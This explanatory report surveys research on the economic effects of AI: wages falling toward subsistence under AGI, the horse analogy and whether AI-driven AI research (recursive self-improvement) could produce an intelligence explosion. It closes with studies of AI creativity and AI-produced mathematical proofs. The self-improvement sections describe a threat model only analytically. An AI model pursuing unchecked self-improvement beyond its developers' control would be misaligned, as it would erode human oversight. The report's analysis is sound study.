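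Hanson's model assumes diminishing returns, so doubling every input, including machines, raises output by only about 70%. This is an important difference from Restrepo's model, where doubling people and compute doubles output. Hanson made the assumption partly to keep growth from accelerating without limit, but it also fits an economy that is short of land or raw materials.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh add such a fixed resource and assume that it receives 10% of national income. Wages then collapse even in the business-as-usual scenario. They peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than machinery, although there are always tasks that only people can do. Because the resource is fixed, each further investment yields less, and investment fails to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh don't compare the final wage with the cost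 of living, so wages may not fall below subsistence.

Matthew Barnett makes that further claim in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in 2025. In the short run, he thinks the scarce input could be ordinary infrastructure, because companies can build computers much faster than railways. He expects rapid innovation to make up for this for many years. But technology has physical limits in the long run. Even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more AI workers will mean less land and energy for each worker, human or artificial.

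Suppose land receives a tenth of national income, and labour (now including AI) and capital both grow a thousandfold, with no new technology or land. In the standard formula that Barnett uses, the wage halves and land rents rise about 500-fold, so an hour's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling productivity would restore the original wage, but it wouldn't make land more affordable, because general improvements in productivity raise rents as much as wages. People who depend on wages would need ways to grow food on much less land, or a source of food that AI had no reason to compete for.

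When wages fell below subsistence in a farming society, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages rose again. AI workers that cost less to run than a person needs to live on remove this check on falling wages, because their numbers can keep growing after wages have fallen too low for people to survive.

Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These probabilities reflect his judgement about regulation, people's preference for human workers and how quickly technology will improve, as well as the economic formula. The argument is stronger for the distant future than for the next 20 years, when technology would still have plenty of room to improve. The limits on land for data centres that Smith proposes could prevent wages from falling this low. Barnett is still optimistic about human welfare overall, because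 people could live on investments, government payments or charity.

### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). He expected people to become less important in production, as horses did on farms when tractors replaced them.

The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, close to the highest number ever, and fewer than 3.4 million by 1958. The timing fits the pattern in Hanson's model. Railways had been spreading for 90 years without making horses redundant, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. Engines that could do the horse's job then made most horses redundant within a few decades. A long period in which machines make workers more valuable is therefore weak evidence that they always will.

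Comparative advantage didn't save horses either. There was always some load a horse could have pulled, but the work wasn't worth the cost of feeding the horse.

The comparison with horses fails in other ways. Horses owned nothing, so they received none of the wealth that tractors created, while people can own land, savings and shares in AI companies. People can also vote for pensions or a tax on AI. And the number of horses fell largely because owners stopped breeding them, a decision that employers can't make about people.

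These differences give people other ways to live if wages fall, but they don't protect wages themselves. They also help people unevenly, because many own very little besides their ability to work. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies might also gain overwhelming political power, which would make votes a less reliable defence. A much more powerful AI might also be able to seize people's property instead of trading with them.

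### Work that stays too expensive to automate

The labour share would stop falling if there were some essential work that AI could never do at any finite cost. The most likely candidate is physical work, where Simon expected people to keep their advantage longer than in problem-solving. Robotics researchers use the term "Moravec's paradox" for the difficulty of automating movements that people find easy.

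Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this idea to Restrepo's framework. Suppose output depends equally on mental and physical work, and only people can do the physical half. As AI makes mental work plentiful, physical work becomes more valuable at the same rate, so workers still receive half of national income and get richer as the economy grows.

This lasts only if automating physical work takes infinite compute or compute stops growing. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10<sup>21</sup> operations, 10 million times as many as for an hour of mental work, and compute grows by 22% a year. AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years, and the labour share drops to half. It takes over physical work after 92 years, and the labour share drops to zero.

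The example's dates mean little because it treats 10<sup>22</sup> operations as a year's worth of computing. On the estimate it cites, the world's AI chips can do roughly that many in a second. Correcting this would bring the last step forward from 92 years to about six, though the example has only half a million full-time workers to replace. Bara also describes Restrepo as assuming that all work is equally hard to automate, but Restrepo's *α* already varies from task to task. The result changes because Bara makes *α* infinite for some physical work, which amounts to assuming that AGI in Restrepo's sense never arrives.

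That may be a reasonable assumption for work in which being human is part of what customers want. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are much of the appeal. They also point out that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment. If they increasingly wanted services that only people could provide, the labour share could settle well above zero. However, the economy doesn't need AI to replace athletes in order to grow, so growth could continue even if Restrepo's definition of AGI is too demanding.

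Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as fast as Restrepo's results require. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. More recently, better algorithms have helped. Between 2014 and 2023, they had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. But algorithms have limits too, and without further gains in efficiency, more computing power would cost proportionally more.

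People could therefore keep many jobs long after AI can do them. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision study estimating that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. The delay would give people more time to save, retrain or change the law, but it wouldn't raise the limit on wages once AI became cheap.

### What economists expect

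Economists' forecasts for the next few decades are much less dramatic than these models' predictions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups about three possible rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the fastest, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including writing Pulitzer-worthy books. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 69 leading economists took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

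If the fastest scenario happened, the economists expected growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in American labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of the country's wealth. These changes are large, but Karger and colleagues point out that all have precedents in the last century or so.

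Part of the fall in participation is due to an ageing population, not AI. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports forecasts for the other scenarios of 59.2% with slow progress and 57% with moderate progress. In the fastest scenario, individual economists' forecasts varied, with a tenth at or below 45.5% and a tenth at or above 61%.

The main results don't include a forecast for wages or the labour share, and participation is a poor substitute for either, because people can stay in work on low pay or stop working because their investments have made them rich. The forecasts also don't directly contradict Restrepo, whose results describe what happens after AI can do all work and compute has grown enormously. But in the survey's fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all. The scenario also describes what AI can do, so the economists could assume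 that companies would be slow to adopt it.

They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI may not settle the argument. About 72% of them supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, while 37% supported a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense if workers can move to jobs that AI still can't do cheaply. If cheap compute holds down pay in every occupation, workers will need another source of income. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

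## Whether AI that improves AI speeds up or slows down

Most models of wages under AGI take AI's progress as given. But if AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement affects how quickly the next one comes. Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky thought each round could come faster than the last, while Chollet expected progress to stay linear. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether better AI increases research output faster than the amount of research needed for each further improvement grows.

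### The returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) express the balance between these effects as a number, *r*. It measures how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips, including its algorithms, training methods and data. When its quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research.

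Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. At *r* = 0.8, one doubling of software takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 doublings of total research, so the total has to grow 2.38-fold. Each doubling therefore needs 2.38 times as much research as the one before it. But the AI doing that research is now twice as productive, so the work takes 2.38/2, or about 1.19, times as long. At *r* = 1.2, the total has to grow only 1.78-fold, and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. The general formula for this factor is

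2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>,

which is exactly 1 when *r* is 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the two cases develop like this:

| Doubling | Time it takes at *r* = 1.2 | Years since the start | Time it takes at *r* = 0.8 | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 1 | 12 months | 1 |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 4.0 | 24 months | 7.3 |
| 10th | 4.2 months | 6.3 | 57 months | 24.6 |
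| 20th | 1.3 months | 8.3 | 323 months | 164 |

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times add up to no more than nine years and two months, however many doublings there are. This implies infinitely good software by then, which is impossible because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall to zero as software approaches that limit.

They think the limit is probably far above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. On the estimate they use, the human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations between birth and the age of 30. Developers used nearly 100 times as many to train the largest AI systems in 2025, which suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently. But that estimate assumes the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. With Restrepo's range of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, the total is between 10<sup>25</sup>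 and 10<sup>27</sup>, and at the top of that range the brain learns less efficiently than those AI systems.

A value below 1 wouldn't keep people ahead of AI. Even at *r* = 0.8, software improves about 1,000-fold in 25 years.

The speed of the first doubling also matters. Eth and Davidson suggest that it might take one month instead of 12, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human employees. At that starting speed, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year even at *r* = 0.7. They consider this roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress, which also benefits from more and better chips. So for the first year or two, a fast start with a low *r* could produce more progress than a slow start with a high *r*.

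Their calculation leaves out the work that researchers duplicate when many of them work in parallel. Including it would make both cases less extreme, with the time per doubling changing more slowly.

### Estimates of *r*

AI doesn't yet do all of its own research, so the estimates are based on research done by people. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, Eth and Davidson report an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

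These figures mostly measure how efficiently software does an existing task, so they miss new abilities and improvements made after the main training. Eth and Davidson adjust for this and get a best guess of between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers also had more computing power every year, which AI working on a fixed set of chips wouldn't have.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a more detailed model built on the same foundations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) presents a new estimate and compares it with those of Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues.

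| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend both above and below 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their work and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier study, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks.

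Tadepalli's figure comes from two growth rates. He estimates that each year the compute AI systems need to do the same task falls by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07.

Both numbers are open to challenge. Published estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for all improvements together. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, these give an *r* between about 0.5 and 2.7. Staff are also only part of research effort. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If staff and chips counted equally, Tadepalli's estimate of *r* would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9, below the threshold.

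### Harder ideas

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

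This work doesn't imply that *r* is below 1, though critics of the intelligence explosion often cite it. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5 for chips, even though each idea became much harder to find. For the cost of computing power, Eth and Davidson report an *r* of about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computer hardware in general, though they think these figures may be too high. Progress in chip-making didn't explode because a high *r* speeds up research only when the product does the research, and chips don't design their own successors.

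The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and adds that the slowest part of a process limits the whole and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear growth in playing strength.

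If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer. So Eth and Davidson's argument doesn't depend on assuming that AI running on twice the compute is twice as intelligent. The chess example is a good reason not to assume that.

Tadepalli objects that this reply implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some research needs an ability that the existing AI lacks, more copies of it won't provide that ability.

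### Work that only people can do

Tadepalli therefore replaces the single condition with two. AI has to become cheaper at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining ones quickly enough.

If AI only becomes cheaper, the work that people still have to do limits how fast research can go. By Amdahl's law, if AI can't do a tenth of the research, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. If AI instead learns new tasks without getting cheaper, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. The number of artificial researchers stays fixed, and their progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

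The 1.07 in the table is Tadepalli's estimate for the first condition. For the second, he uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research that only people could do before.

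That gives a return of 3.45 on the second condition, above the threshold of 1, but with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate is based on 96 tasks, which he has to assume represent how AI researchers spend their time. Choosing what to work on may be hard for AI for reasons mostly unrelated to how long it takes.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that cost is the more likely obstacle, since it gave the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

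### Experiments and training time

AI researchers would also need compute to test their ideas. Neither of Tadepalli's conditions covers this, because the compute in his model only runs the researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can largely replace the other, while if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose a company has 1,000 times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments, and the two start out equally important. With an elasticity of 2, the standard formula gives about 266 times as much effective research. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gives just under twice as much, and no number of extra researchers could raise it above twice.

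Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so the changes in the companies' spending should indicate how easily they could swap one for the other.

They tried two versions of the model and got opposite answers. The first uses the total amount of compute available for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest AI models, so each one needs more compute as models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

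Under the first version, an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. Under the second, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because a fixed team of people would then produce an explosion without AI's help.

The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job adverts and similar sources. They had one figure for the split between research and training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and assumed it applied to every company and year. If the ratio actually changed, this assumption would distort the results, though a constant error would not. The second version is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run.

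Eth and Davidson think AI could partly get around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch mistakes before wasting a run. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if each new generation behaves differently from smaller models, the important experiments will still need a lot of compute, however good the researchers are.

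Training also takes time, typically several months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training could shorten each run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. However, a company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten runs has less of those gains to use for improving the AI.

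In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. Progress can still accelerate if it doesn't. Suppose every generation takes two months, and the first is 2 times as good as its predecessor, the second 4 times, the third 8 times and so on. After a year the AI is about two million times better than at the start, but it never becomes infinitely good. The difference between these two kinds of growth would hardly matter to anyone whose job is at stake.

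### Why automated science need not explode

Restrepo also considers what happens when AI does all scientific work, not just AI research. In his model, technology grows faster when more compute goes into science. Growth slows as technology advances because ideas get harder to find, and β measures how quickly this happens. If compute grows at a steady rate *g* and a constant fraction of it goes to science, technology eventually grows at *g*/β and output at *g*(1 + 1/β).

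Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2. Technology then grows by 10% a year and the economy by 30%, compared with 20% without the automated science. That is far faster than any country has ever sustained and would double output about every two and a half years, but the growth rate stays at 30%. Restrepo concludes that explosive economic growth would require compute itself to grow explosively.

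Restrepo's result is consistent with Eth and Davidson's work. He assumes that the compute needed to replace an hour of scientific work eventually stops falling, which in their terms means software has reached its limit. He describes the economy after that point, whereas Eth and Davidson consider how fast software might get there.

He also takes the growth of compute as given. If a richer economy spent a constant share of its output on chips, and chip prices did not rise, the supply of compute would grow faster as technology improved. That would remove the condition that keeps his growth rate steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include this loop in their most complete model, but they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop. Construction is slow, and people can block it. In the United States, local opposition stopped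 at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How much AI contributes to AI research now

Anthropic reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These numbers measure activity, and activity can increase much faster than results. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be adding work that wasn't worth the effort before AI made it easier.

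Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its model development AI has automated. It divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one was. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and as Tadepalli notes, it hasn't published the list of tasks or the rating for each, so outsiders can't check them.

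Anthropic also compared the quality of its researchers' decisions about what to do next with that of Claude's. Models from 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In tests developers published in 2026, AI generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software run better, but it often failed at complicated debugging.

Estimates of the overall effect on productivity vary. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. People aren't good at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

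Cunningham and colleagues used the Anthropic survey to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that AI would keep improving faster and faster without more people or chips. They measured AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their figures, the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

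Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies disagreed about whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain since then would be about 9% per point, while 15% per point would make the gain more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, and the conclusion is stronger because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the effect of each point is growing.

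The 15% threshold depends on *r*, though. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at the same rate as research effort grows, so *r* is 1. If Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 were right, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and a fourfold gain would be just enough. A twofold gain, from the top of METR's survey, would be enough only if *r* were above about 3.5. The evidence better supports "not yet", but only if the company's staff overestimated how much Claude helps them.

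A loop that is too weak today could also become strong enough later. People still do much of the research, so an improvement in AI speeds up only part of it. Once AI does nearly all the research, that limit disappears and the outcome depends more directly on *r*. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

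### What would settle it

More reports of AI doing research won't settle the question by themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater participation by AI doesn't show that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next in a sustained process. AI could do 90% of AI research whether *r* was 1.2 or 0.8.

The most direct test would be for a company to have AI do its research for two years without adding staff or chips. *r* would be above 1 if each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the one before, and below 1 if each took longer. No company is likely to do this on purpose, but a shortage of chips could have a similar effect.

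Until then, the best evidence would come from comparing the growth rates of research spending and software efficiency. Suppose a company's spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, adjusted for prices, triples in a year. If its software becomes four times as efficient in that time, *r* is about 1.3, and if it becomes only twice as efficient, *r* is about 0.6. A new model's higher test scores aren't enough to calculate *r*, because part of the improvement comes from training with more compute.

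Companies hold most of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they use to train each model and how they divide their research budgets. They would also like companies to randomly vary how much staff and experimental compute each team gets, which would help to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two models. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

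A few fast doublings could still be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the software than others. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the compute. If AI makes one step need almost no compute, the total nearly halves, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other step. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Fast doublings would therefore be evidence for an *r* above 1 only if they continued after the easy improvements had run out.

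The acceleration could also be limited to easily checked work such as programming and mathematics. Progress there may be enough to keep AI research speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It could quickly produce new proofs and better software while AI's ability at work that is harder to check, such as fiction or history, improved no faster than before.

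## How good and how original AI's creative and intellectual work is

Forecasters used to rank fiction and mathematics among the work that machines were least likely to take over. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They put the chance at about 4% for writers and about 5% for mathematicians. Both jobs need creative intelligence, which Frey and Osborne expected to be hard to automate. They used Boden's definition of creativity, and thought the main obstacle was that nobody could state what makes a work valuable clearly enough to program it.

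In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, wrote that they had never seen a truly creative machine and expected people to keep an advantage in coming up with new ideas. They quoted a remark attributed to Picasso that computers are useless because they can only give answers.

Engineers have since found a way round Frey and Osborne's obstacle. Nobody has written down what makes a poem good, but a language model can learn much of it from examples and from people's choices between drafts. How well this works varies a lot between kinds of work. Most of the published experiments tested models that companies have since replaced.

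### Lists of unrelated words

Psychologists often measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software estimates how far apart the words are in meaning, based on the contexts in which they usually appear, so "cat" and "parliament" are farther apart than "cat" and "dog". The score is the average distance across all 21 pairs of the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100. Most people score between 74 and 82.

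Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) compared several language models with 100,000 people on a creativity test in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*. The best models beat the average person. But the more creative half of the people outscored every model on average, and the most creative tenth did so by a wider margin.

The test measures variety within a single list, so it doesn't detect a model repeating the same words across lists. GPT-4, a 2023 model, put "microscope" in about 70% of its lists. People's most common word, "car", appeared in fewer than 2% of theirs. A thousand people would therefore produce a much wider range of words than a thousand runs of GPT-4, even if the average scores were the same.

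Word-list tests also don't measure whether ideas are valuable, which Boden's definition requires as well as novelty. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well on the test, but the result would be useless. Psychologists use these tests because people who do well on them tend to achieve more in creative fields, as *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) notes. That link may not hold for a model, which could score well without the other abilities that creative work requires.

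The same paper points out that experiments of this type contradict one another, with people doing better in some and models in others, probably because the methods differ. The results depend partly on which people take part. A model can be better than the average person but worse than anyone who does creative work for a living.

### Fiction

AI can make individual stories better while making stories in general more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, an experiment with 293 writers and 600 readers. Each writer wrote a story of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others for up to five. Readers rated the last group's stories about 8% more novel than those by people working alone. The writers who had scored worst on a word-list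 test gained the most, while the best scorers gained almost nothing.

Stories by writers who could get one idea from GPT-4 were about 11% more similar to each other than stories by people who worked alone. Each writer has good reason to accept the help, even if readers end up with less variety.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had graduates of creative writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written which.

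When the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writers, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of the AI's writing, where 1 would mean no preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. The experts now preferred the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

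This suggests that the weak prose in the first round came largely from how companies train chatbots, rather than from a fixed limit on what a language model can write. But the task was to imitate styles that the 50 authors had already created, and a 450-word passage doesn't need a plot that holds together for 300 pages.

Without human guidance, AI may produce a narrow range of ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and tested more than 70 models. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The researchers reported that the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If models from rival companies produce the same ideas, a writer can't get more variety by switching between them.

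In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked what each metaphor compared time to and found that the metaphors didn't fall into two groups. They also objected to the study's use of the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, because any two metaphors about time are more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. They still found some extra similarity after allowing for this, but they also found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. They don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

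For human writers, a comparison with people given the same request is more useful, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. That experiment found a modest narrowing, but it used a model that is now old.

### Research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked 49 researchers in language technology to propose one project each, and had an AI system propose projects on the same topics. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed the duplicates (about 95% of the total) and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8.

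The follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the change in the average scores:

| Measure | Change for AI's ideas | Change for researchers' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
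| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers expected AI's ideas to be more effective than the researchers', scoring them 6.00 and 4.83 respectively. After the ideas were tried, the researchers' ideas scored higher, at 4.78 to 4.13, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that AI's ideas lost their lead, but not that the researchers' ideas were more effective.

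The two studies got different results because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether its method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did. Reviewers also expect more rigour from a finished project, but if that alone had caused the drop in the AI ideas' scores, the scores for the researchers' ideas should have fallen just as far.

The AI system probably made matters worse by picking the best of a large number of ideas by how they read, which favours ideas that sound better than they are. The researchers knew from experience which methods tend to fail. They were also not submitting their best work, since on average they rated their ideas as only slightly better than their usual ones. So when the ideas were tested, the researchers' fairly ordinary ones caught up with those the AI had selected as its best.

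An AI system could improve its choices by learning from the results of experiments, which *The Ideation-Execution Gap* suggests as a next step. Asking another AI to judge the proposals may not be enough. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus too much on technical correctness and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

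### Mathematical proofs

AI has produced its most impressive original work in mathematics, where a proof checker can provide feedback almost immediately. Results on tests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 are weak evidence of originality, because the problems already have known answers. Solutions to open problems are better evidence, if the problems really were unsolved.

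In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on the website listing the problems only meant that its owner didn't know of a solution.

Seven months later, an OpenAI model did solve a fairly well-known Erdős problem, and much bigger claims followed:

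| Claim | Month in 2026 | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | September | The computer-checked proof passes, but it doesn't match the written one |
| OpenAI: 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results | October | Computer-checked proofs for about 42% of the main results; 3 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |
| OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound | October | Five outside physicists accept the computer-checked proof |
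| Levent Alpöge and Claude: the Riemann hypothesis is true | November | Several independent proof checkers accept it |

All four claims rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the statement being proved is the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, because Lean can't check that.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's result is that, under these equations, a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations stop working. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which would cost roughly $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. That is about $7 to $11 per hour for each agent, far less than a mathematician earns, though there is no reason to think an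 hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a mathematician's.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

It isn't clear how independent the solution was. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been approaching a solution using AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of progress on the prize problems. Buckmaster believes OpenAI also knew what approach the two were taking. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

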